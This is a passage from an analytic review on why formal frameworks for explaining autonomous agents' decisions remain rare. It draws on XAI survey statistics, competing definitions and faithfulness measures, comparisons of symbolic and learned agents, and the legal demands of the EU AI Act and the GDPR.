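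The most relevant figure comes from *Position*, in which Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that XAI researchers should work on definitions and evaluation before inventing more methods. They collected 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes/no questions about each. Only 11% contained a formal definition of explainability or interpretability, while 77% offered a new method as their main contribution. User studies also appeared in 11%. Roughly 20% emphasised theory, but the theory usually concerned side issues.

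Gemini classified papers by whether their authors claimed to give a formal definition, not by whether the definition was good. A paper could get a "yes" for mathematically defining a quantity nobody can measure, such as Ciatto and colleagues' degree of interpretability, or a "no" for relying on an exact definition from earlier work without restating it. The share of papers with a usable definition could therefore be lower or higher than 11%.

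The figure is also imprecise. To check Gemini, the researchers themselves answered 25 randomly chosen questions about papers and agreed with it on 22 (88%). These checks were spread over 20 questions, about one each, so we don't know how accurate Gemini was about definitions. An error rate of 12% on that question would mean about 74 wrong answers, more than the number of papers with a definition (about 62, judging by the percentages for each conference).

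The 11% is an average over six conference editions, which ranged from 7% at NeurIPS 2023 to 16% at ICML 2023. Moshkovitz and colleagues date the sample to 2023 and 2024, although one of the six editions is ICLR 2025. They also applied the same procedure to two other 2025 conferences and found formal definitions in no papers at CVPR (computer vision) and in 3.6% of papers at ACL (language), but the percentages suggest samples of only 26 and 56 papers. The evidence that the share is low is therefore good, though the exact figure is uncertain.

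For autonomous agents, the larger problem is that Gemini kept only papers mainly about explaining machine-learning models, so a paper on a BDI program or a planner would not have qualified. Much of the formal work on agents also appears elsewhere, at conferences on planning, logic and multi-agent systems, or at general AI conferences such as IJCAI, where Chakraborti and colleagues presented model reconciliation. The 11% measures how often machine-learning researchers define what they mean by an explanation, and researchers who study agents may do so more or less often.

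### What reviews of explainable agents count

Four reviews come closer to the subject, but none of them records how many papers define explanation formally.

The oldest survey, *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019), covers 62 papers from 2008 to 2018. In 22 of them, the researchers did not say what architecture produced the explanations. In another 18 they used an ad hoc architecture, and in nine they used BDI agents. A formal framework needs a model of the agent, so the 22 papers without a stated architecture probably don't contain a framework, while the other 40 may or may not. Anjomshoae and colleagues also found that 39 papers had no theoretical background, by which they meant theories from psychology and the social sciences. They had no category for formal definitions, and they listed the paper on model reconciliation under communicating intentions,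 alongside work on robots that signal with lights.

Sado and colleagues reviewed work from 2016 to 2020 and call studies of explainable goal-driven agents, both formal and informal, "sparse". They sort the studies by the agent's architecture, its application, how observable its workings are, and whether the method carries over to other domains.

*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies of systems that explain themselves, a group that overlaps with autonomous agents. Only 56 of the studies defined explainability, even implicitly, so at most about 53% could have defined it formally. The true share is probably far lower, since most definitions in words are not formal.

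*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), the largest of the four, covers more than 250 works up to 2024 on agents that learn by trial and error. Of these, 176 explain a whole policy, 90 single actions and 13 sequences of actions, with some works counted more than once. About 30 of the 176 come from researchers whose main aim was something other than explanation, such as better performance, but whose policies or models happened to be readable.

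These numbers show what researchers try to explain, but they don't directly measure how precisely researchers define it. The methods provide some indirect evidence. Of the 90 works on single actions, 47 use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the agent, or the scoring techniques SHAP and LIME. SHAP has an exact mathematical basis, but a score for each input doesn't determine which inputs count as the reason for the action.

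Despite its size, the survey omits a formal work, the 2023 paper by Bassan and colleagues, which presents a method for explaining sequences of actions by learned agents. The survey lists only 13 works in that group, so missing even one matters.

### Why the 11% may not carry over to agents

Several reviews have counted user studies, and together they show how much a percentage can depend on the choice of papers. The widest review, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025), found 18,254 papers through keywords, narrowed these to 253 with terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation, and confirmed a human study in 128.

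| Papers counted | Number of papers | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability in general (Suh and colleagues) | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| Explainability at three machine-learning conferences (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | 617 | 11% |
| Agents that learn by trial and error (Saulières) | 238 | 23% |
| Agents and robots, 2008–2018 (Anjomshoae and colleagues) | 62 | 59% |

Some of this spread comes from differences in method. Suh and colleagues would have missed any study that used none of their search terms, and the samples come from different years. But the share also rises as the papers get closer to robots that work with people, which makes sense because those researchers have an obvious audience to test. The share of papers with formal definitions could vary just as widely. It might be higher in planning, where researchers already describe the task in logic, and lower in robotics.

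At least six frameworks for explaining agents' decisions have all four parts of a formal framework, or come close. Winikoff and colleagues have one for goal-plan trees, Chakraborti and colleagues and Vasileiou and colleagues each have one for plans, Nashed and colleagues have one for Markov decision processes, Bassan and colleagues have one for neural networks that act over several steps, and Alkhiyami and colleagues have one for interacting machines. A thorough search would find more, but even several dozen would be a small minority compared with the 238 papers that Saulières places directly in the field of explaining learned agents. It is therefore reasonable to say that few exist relative to the size of the field, although the number is not negligible.

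### Claims to be first

Researchers who do formal work often report finding little earlier work like theirs. In 2023, Bassan and colleagues described their paper as a first attempt at formally defining sufficient reasons for decisions over several steps. They wrote that earlier formal work had dealt only with networks that make isolated decisions, and that existing methods for explaining learned agents were heuristic and did not guarantee correctness. In 2026, Winikoff reported knowing of no earlier work that generated contrastive explanations of BDI agents' actions, and cited only work on why such agents select their goals.

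Such statements are better evidence of a particular gap than of rarity across the field. In 2021, Tsirtsis and colleagues had already published an exact method for explaining sequences of actions, but it used counterfactuals instead of sufficient reasons. Winikoff also mentions contrastive explanations in driving and robotics. Almost any framework can be called the first of its kind if it is described narrowly enough, and researchers have an incentive to describe their work that way.

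The gap that Winikoff describes is still surprising, because Harbers and colleagues were generating explanations for BDI agents by 2010, and "why this instead of that?" is a common question to ask about an action. At least one other method, by Davies and Esfandiari, now answers such questions from an agent's log.

### How much different communities share

There is better evidence that research communities share few frameworks. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) list eight subfields of XAI, on topics such as an agent's memory, its social awareness and the culture around it. They complain that each subfield develops explanations for its own component, whereas a person dealing with the whole agent needs an integrated account. Anjomshoae and colleagues had used the names of two of these subfields, "explainable agency" and "goal-driven XAI",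 for the same thing.

Planning and machine learning are similarly separate. Saulières puts explainable planning in a section on "related domains", outside the main count, and urges researchers who explain learned agents to give it more attention. That section includes the proofs by Seegebarth and colleagues and the work on model reconciliation. Of the 238 papers in the main count, only 55 compare their explanations with those from another method. That makes it hard to tell whether a new method improves on an old one, even when both explain the same kind of agent.

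Researchers can also define the same term separately within months of each other. In June 2026, Beyer and colleagues defined self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. In August, Leue and colleagues compared several published definitions of an explainable system, each of the form "S is explainable if and only if…", and added their own. They call a system self-explainable if it is explainable and is itself the system that provides the explanation.

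Suppose a separate program reads the coffee agent's log as the agent works and tells colleagues why it makes its trips. Beyer and colleagues explicitly allow an outside component like this because they treat it as part of an extended system. Under the definition by Leue and colleagues, the coffee agent is self-explainable only if we count the program as part of the agent. The two definitions may agree once we decide what belongs to the agent, but readers have to work that out themselves, and the answer affects which systems a review would count.

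The research communities do share some ideas. Several of the methods that Saulières lists for learned agents build on Halpern and Pearl's structural causal models, and hitting sets help to explain both plans and neural networks. None of these reviews measures how often one community adopts another's definition of an explanation, so the evidence for limited sharing is indirect and consists of separate terms, separate literatures and few comparisons.

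### Whether anyone uses them

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people with direct experience of explanation methods. They report answers from 34 respondents who had used methods that explain a model after training, and leave out nine who had used only models readable by design. Each respondent described a recent project and could choose several answers to most questions.

When asked why they had picked a method, 18 of the 34 respondents said it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 said it was popular. Only 10 cited rigorous research and testing. Together, the respondents had used 40 different methods. Feature attribution methods, which score the influence of each input, were the most popular type, with 24 mentions spread across 16 methods.

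Fifteen of the 34 people (44%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Twelve had used a quantitative measure of correctness, four had run a user study, and eight had not evaluated correctness at all. Five of those eight assumed the explanations were right because they matched what they expected, so they could miss an explanation that was plausible but unfaithful. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them significantly or moderately.

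The survey is weak evidence about formal frameworks for agents. It didn't cover agents, and "rigorous research" is a much broader category than a formal definition. Nine respondents had used counterfactual explanations, some of which have exact definitions, but the results have no separate category for sufficient reasons or actual causes. Most respondents were academics, with only six from industry, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The survey does show that many people who use explanations, including researchers, choose a method without a firm way to tell whether its output is correct.

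The reviews of agents give a more direct indication. Beyer and colleagues found only 24 studies that met their definition of self-explainability, and say they had to interpret it somewhat flexibly to find that many. Most of the approaches were still conceptual or at the proof-of-concept stage. One team had used a model car to test its method for explaining anomalies, and another had tried its design in a smart-home scenario. Bassan and colleagues likewise describe their software as a proof-of-concept tool.

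This suggests that few frameworks have reached everyday use, but a review of published papers is a poor way to measure that. A company could build a formal explanation into a warehouse robot without publishing anything, and a widely cited framework could have no users outside a laboratory. Someone would have to survey the companies that build and run autonomous agents, and none of these researchers did.

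## Why formal frameworks remain rare

Formal frameworks for explaining agents' decisions may be rare because researchers can't agree on a definition, learned agents don't come with a model, or exact answers take too long to compute. Other possible reasons are that people gain too little from formal explanations, researchers habitually favour other work, or the law doesn't require proof. Several of these reasons could be true together, but they don't all apply to the same agents, so comparing different kinds of agent gives a rough test of some of them.

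### Disagreement about what an explanation is

Researchers have complained about definitions for years. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021) collects the challenges raised in 58 papers, most of them surveys. Of these, 23 called for more formalism, and no other challenge came up in more than ten. The field had no agreed account of what an explanation is, and researchers used different names for the same concept and the same name for different concepts.

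Formal frameworks seem to be rare because researchers don't agree on what an explanation is. A formal framework needs an exact condition for when something explains a decision, and researchers can't write that condition without first agreeing on a definition.

But a research group can write an exact definition without anyone else's agreement. Sufficient reasons, actual causes and model reconciliation all have exact conditions, and they coexist even though they treat the coffee agent's two cards differently. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider missing definitions a serious problem, yet they cite counterfactual explanations as a type with a precise objective, which is to find the smallest change to the input that would change the output.

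Even narrower terms can be defined exactly in several ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares published measures of how faithful an explanation is to a model. Two of them use the inputs that the explanation cites. *Sufficiency* is how much the model's support for the decision falls when it sees only those inputs, so a low score is good. *Comprehensiveness* is how much that support falls when those inputs are removed, so a high score is good.

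We can apply both to today's trip to the kitchen. Let the support be the probability that the coffee agent goes there, and let a coin toss replace every fact that we remove:

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann was out | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ann was out, and it had its own card | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ann was out, and both cards were available | 0 | 0.625 |

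Mentioning one card improves an explanation's sufficiency, but mentioning the second adds nothing. Comprehensiveness improves only once the explanation mentions both cards. Shanklin and colleagues show that for some models the two measures rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

They argue that these measures express one shared requirement, that an explanation should accurately represent the model's behaviour. This requirement leaves open which comparisons to make, which of the model's responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can settle some of these choices. For example, a colleague who wants to keep the agent out of the kitchen needs to know about both cards, so comprehensiveness suits them better.

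Disagreement therefore better explains why the existing frameworks differ so much than why there are so few. It probably also reduces their use. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, eight of the 34 respondents said they hadn't known which method to choose, and nine said it was unclear how to set a method's parameters. Users of LIME, for instance, must choose which inputs count as similar to the one under study, but the method doesn't specify what that choice means for the explanation.

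### Learned agents lack an explicit model

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) distinguishes agents that people program from agents that learn. It is easy to determine whether a BDI agent acted with a given intention, because the agent derives its decisions explicitly from its beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent that learned by trial and error plans only implicitly and has no stored intention to look up. A formal framework needs a model from which we can derive what the agent does, and learned agents seem to lack one.

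However, a trained network is itself an exact model of the agent's choices, because anyone who has it can input a situation and get the action. Bassan and colleagues needed only the network to define sufficient reasons for single decisions. The network lacks a description in terms of goals, options and preferences, so definitions like Winikoff's can't be applied to it, but others can.

The argument is much stronger when it concerns the agent's surroundings. To explain a run of several steps, we need to know which states can follow which. The rules of a grid game provide this information. For a robot with noisy sensors, or a language model agent that can write to anyone in the building, somebody has to build a model of these transitions, and a false assumption in it can invalidate the explanation. This is probably a large part of why most formal work on learned agents concerns small simulated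 tasks.

### Exact explanations cost too much

Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's decision is very hard, and Bassan and colleagues tested explanations of whole runs only on tiny networks. *Towards Responsible AI* also describes formal verification of agents' software as often infeasible. If a framework can't return an answer in a reasonable time, researchers have little incentive to develop it and companies little incentive to use it.

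Computational difficulty should discourage people from computing explanations more than from defining them. Halpern and Pearl's first definition of an actual cause was hard to check, yet other researchers built on their approach. An exact definition can also be relaxed into one that requires less computation. For example, a minimal sufficient reason, which contains nothing unnecessary, can be easier to find than the smallest one.

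The amount of computation required is a good explanation for why exact methods haven't been applied to large networks and long runs, but it can't account for a shortage of frameworks for agents whose decisions take little computation to explain.

### Symbolic agents as a test

Missing models and heavy computation do not fully explain why formal frameworks are rare, because the frameworks are rare even for symbolic agents. BDI programs, planners and agents written in logic all have explicit models, and an efficient algorithm computes Winikoff's explanations of BDI agents.

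| Type of agent | What the model contains | Cost of an exact explanation | Formal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI program | Goals, plans and conditions | Low | The goal-plan definition and its contrastive version |
| Planner | Facts, actions, costs and a goal | Often high | Proofs of necessity, model reconciliation in two forms, and forced alternative plans |
| Agent written in answer set programming | Rules and norms | Depends on the solver | Lists of the norms that an alternative would break |

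Planning has a fair number of frameworks, while BDI and logic-based agents have few. Researchers were generating explanations for BDI agents by 2010, but the full goal-plan definition dates from 2022 and the contrastive version from 2026. In July 2026, *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* still described its goal as exploring ways to build such a framework.

The comparison with planning especially weakens the argument that formal frameworks are rare because explanations take too much computation. Computing exact explanations can take hours for a planner and takes little time for a BDI program, yet planners have more frameworks.

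This test is limited because the table covers only the accounts examined here, and because a small research community will produce few frameworks even if everyone in it works on them. A fair comparison would use the share of papers on each type of agent that define an explanation exactly, but nobody has counted those papers. The result still shows that a readable model and a fast algorithm don't guarantee formal frameworks, so there must be other causes.

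One likely cause is disagreement about what makes a decision correct. Planning researchers shared definitions of a valid plan and an optimal plan, so they could define an explanation as whatever makes the plan valid or optimal for the listener. BDI programming has no equally standard definition of the best choice. Winikoff and colleagues had to decide what counts as a reason before they could define an explanation, and they took the answer from psychology. Agreement about correct decisions may therefore matter more than agreement about explanation.

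People may also have assumed that symbolic agents needed little explaining. Čyras and colleagues note that early expert systems, which applied rules written by specialists, were often described as explainable simply because they were symbolic. They reject this reasoning for modern systems. Answer set programming and constraint programming, for example, use techniques that a person can read but whose workings are still hard to explain.

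Expert systems show why a readable model isn't enough. The first generation explained a conclusion by listing the rules that led to it, which told users little about the system's goals or problem-solving strategy. A second generation added explanations of strategy. Later researchers also tried to take into account what the user already knew, much as model reconciliation does.

The coffee agent's program has the same limitation. Anyone can read it, but reading it doesn't settle whether "it had money" is a reason for today's trip. Settling that requires a condition for what counts as a reason, and a person who thinks the program is already transparent may see no need for one.

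### People gain too little from them

If people do no better with a provably correct explanation than with a plausible one, companies have no reason to pay for correctness. Winikoff's experiment provides some support for this premise, because explanations that met an exact definition produced no more trust than no explanation.

Few researchers test explanations on people at all, and Winikoff's results are from 2026, so this argument doesn't explain why frameworks were rare before then. The experiment also didn't compare correct explanations with incorrect ones. And explanations can help in ways that a survey of ordinary users won't detect, such as exposing a mistake in a robot's objective.

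It is more plausible that people often get what they want from an explanation without finding out whether it is correct. Of the 34 respondents in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug a model. Most said explanations had helped, although many didn't know how to check them.

Correctness matters more for debugging than for building trust, because an explanation can raise trust even if it is false. Someone debugging the coffee agent will discover that the price explanation is wrong if they act on it, because making the shop's coffee free won't change where the agent goes. Someone who only wants reassurance may never find out. Demand for correct explanations should therefore be strongest among developers and auditors, and weak among people who can't or don't act on the explanations they receive.

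### Research habits

Researchers who want to explain an agent can adapt a method made for classifiers, such as SHAP, or invent a new one. Both are easier than working out what counts as a correct explanation, and conferences readily accept papers with new methods. Formal frameworks may be rare because the work that produces them is slow and brings little credit.

Papers from machine-learning conferences seem to fit this pattern. Most of those that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined proposed a new method, and few contained a formal definition. The most common topics were explanations in terms of learned concepts (31%), mechanistic interpretability (19%) and scores for individual inputs (18%). None of these was designed to explain a choice among actions over time.

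But Gemini answered separate questions about whether a paper proposes a method and whether it defines an explanation, so a paper could get a "yes" for both. The work by Bassan and colleagues, for example, contains exact definitions and new algorithms. A high share of method papers is also normal in engineering, and without figures for other areas of machine learning we can't tell whether the share in explainability is unusual.

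Researchers do consider correctness. In the same sample, 56% of papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but they used different tests, and an explanation method can pass one and fail another. Moshkovitz and colleagues want authors to state an exact goal and make claims that an experiment could refute. They also want reviewers to treat a well-formulated problem or a careful evaluation as a contribution in its own right.

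There is good evidence that researchers studying learned agents inherit methods from work on classifiers. About half of the works on single actions in Saulières's survey use saliency maps, SHAP or LIME. This cause is much less plausible for BDI agents, because their researchers mostly used goals and beliefs from the start. They may have preferred building systems that produce explanations to defining what the explanations had to satisfy. Harbers and colleagues' fixed patterns, which came twelve years before the goal-plan definition, are consistent with this preference.

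### Should foundations come first?

Moshkovitz and colleagues think researchers have worked in the wrong order, developing methods before anyone had established what the methods were for or how to tell whether they worked. They want machine-learning researchers to give priority to definitions and evaluation, though not to stop developing methods. They exempt research on model internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding.

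One reasonable argument against developing formal frameworks is that many existing methods may be misleading, in which case a theory built around them would be wasted effort. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations include goals and tests for future methods as well as theorems about current ones. Another reasonable argument is that informal methods can help people now, while theory takes years. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that quick results can be useful but expect sound principles to save more effort in the long run.

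Deep learning engineers found network designs and training procedures that worked well before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. Explanation methods may develop in the same way, with researchers formalising them after they prove useful.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning could progress without a theory because benchmarks showed whether a new network predicted better, so people could discard bad ideas. Explainability has no comparable measure of progress. A new saliency map may look more convincing than the old one without being more accurate, and tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results about which is better, so more methods would add to the confusion.

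This is a good reply, but it mainly shows that the field needs a measure of success. Researchers could have one without first agreeing on what an explanation is, by comparing many methods on tasks like the truck problem used by Vasileiou and colleagues, in which people had to correct a faulty plan.

Performance on a task, though, measures only the situations in the test. Suppose Ben believes that the coffee agent prefers the kitchen to the shop because kitchen coffee is free. If he knows that the kitchen machine needs a card, he will correctly predict every choice until the shop starts giving its coffee away. Checking his explanation against a definition of faithfulness would reveal the mistake earlier, because the agent's rule doesn't include price. An exact definition therefore covers cases that nobody thought to test, although task performance can still show which explanations are useful.

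Work on agents has succeeded whether formal definitions came first or later. The fixed patterns for BDI agents preceded a full definition, while model reconciliation started with definitions, and researchers then looked for faster ways to meet them. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a researcher may start from an application, a desired property or a definition, provided that the parts eventually fit together. This history gives no reason to insist on starting with theory, but it supports their view that someone eventually has to develop it.

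### What law and standards demand

A company that must explain its decisions might pay for a formal framework if the law required proof that the explanations were correct. If a readable account is enough to comply, as appears to be the case under the European Union's AI Act, the company can use something cheaper.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on AI. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights (Springlex, *Recital 171 Right to explanation of decision*, 2024). Neither the article nor the recital defines a correct explanation or requires proof. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*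 (2026), legislators added the article late in the drafting process.

The right is also narrow. It covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must rely on a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. An agent that screens job applicants could qualify, but a warehouse robot that moves shelves would not. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that the duty applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

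The date from which Article 86 applies is not entirely clear. Formally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. But in July 2026 the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that these include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

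The official text on EUR-Lex doesn't amend Article 86, so its right to an explanation is in force, but the rules that determine which systems it covers are not. It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027. The Act will also not apply to high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

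Other laws come closer to requiring faithful explanations. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman whom an Austrian mobile operator had refused a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court interpreted an older right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) quotes the judgment as saying that the explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", which rules out a plausible story that had nothing to do with the decision.

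The court also held that neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every computational step is enough. It suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual question that several formal frameworks could answer exactly.

American law similarly requires a lender that refuses someone credit to state its principal reasons, which Shanklin and colleagues read as a requirement for faithful explanations. They examine a bank's proposed procedure, which chooses a fixed number of reasons using a score similar to SHAP. The legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open, so a lender could try to give truthful reasons and still not know exactly which test they have to pass.

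The same gap appears when researchers assess methods against the AI Act. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) translate the Act's duties into properties such as faithfulness and robustness, then rate ten popular methods from 1 to 5 on each. They used ChatGPT to propose initial ratings, then revised all of them using the literature. Exact SHAP values received a 5 both for including only inputs that influence the output and for leaving out only irrelevant ones.

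In Bassan and colleagues' harder test, by contrast, SHAP's highest-scoring inputs were rarely enough to force the decision. A company could therefore choose a method with top faithfulness scores and still have no guarantee about any particular decision. Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores do not prove legal compliance.

Standards might eventually close the gap. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is more relevant to autonomous agents than Article 86 because it also covers robots and vehicles. It sets levels of transparency for different groups of people. At the higher levels for users, users can ask a system why it just did something or what it would do in a given situation. Formal frameworks address these same questions, but the standard doesn't require proof that the answers are correct.

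The EU is also preparing technical standards for high-risk systems, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025). The rest were still in development after the standards bodies had missed two deadlines.

Weak legal demand can't be a major cause of the scarcity so far. Frameworks for planning developed without any legal requirement, and only three of the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues gave regulatory compliance as a goal. The scarcity may also weaken legal demand. Saeed and Omlin report a concern among researchers that a legal right to an explanation would be a "dead letter" without technology that can produce one. Legislators can hardly require a proof that nobody knows how to provide for a large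 network. But they could create demand by specifying an exact test for cases where one is feasible.

### Scattered under other names

Formal frameworks may be overlooked rather than rare. Čyras and colleagues make the best case for this. They review explanation across what they call machine reasoning, which includes logic programming, constraint solving, theorem proving, argumentation and planning. Some of this work goes back more than four decades, yet they find that general surveys of explainable AI largely ignore it and concentrate on machine learning. They warn that researchers may reinvent old solutions as a result.

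The meta-survey by Saeed and Omlin lists only one paper under "explainable agency" and two under "explainable planning", although planning researchers had been publishing formal accounts of explanation since at least 2012. Seegebarth and colleagues described theirs as a way of making plans clearer to users, so a search for "explainable AI" could easily have missed it.

Different names can also hide the same mathematics. Logicians call a sufficient reason an implicant, and other researchers call it an abductive explanation. Researchers in description logics, which are languages for organising knowledge, use the term "axiom pinpointing" for finding a smallest set of statements from which a conclusion follows. Ciabattoni and colleagues use a similar method to explain why a norm applies.

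Research on agents has also missed work outside AI. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield (2026) says that researchers on multi-agent systems have engaged too little with research on accountability in other fields, including how people account for their actions and demand that others do the same. Cranefield considers this a major obstacle to building agents that can take part in such exchanges.

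This view is right about the tools but less convincing about complete frameworks for agents. Much of the scattered work explains why a conclusion follows from a set of statements, or why a set of constraints has no solution. It could explain, for example, why the coffee agent must leave a colleague's card alone. Explaining why the agent took the card anyway would also require the agent's options, its state at the time and the rule by which it chose. Verification research has a similar limit, since most of it aims to show that a policy is safe rather than to identify the reasons for an action.

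Čyras and colleagues describe explainability in multi-agent systems as under-explored, and they wrote in 2020 that interest in explaining symbolic systems was only just picking up again.

Reviewers could find out how much is missing by searching for papers that contain all four parts of a formal framework, under any name, rather than for the word "explainable". If they found hundreds of frameworks, the field would mainly need people to translate between them, but if they found a few dozen, researchers would still have to write most of the definitions.
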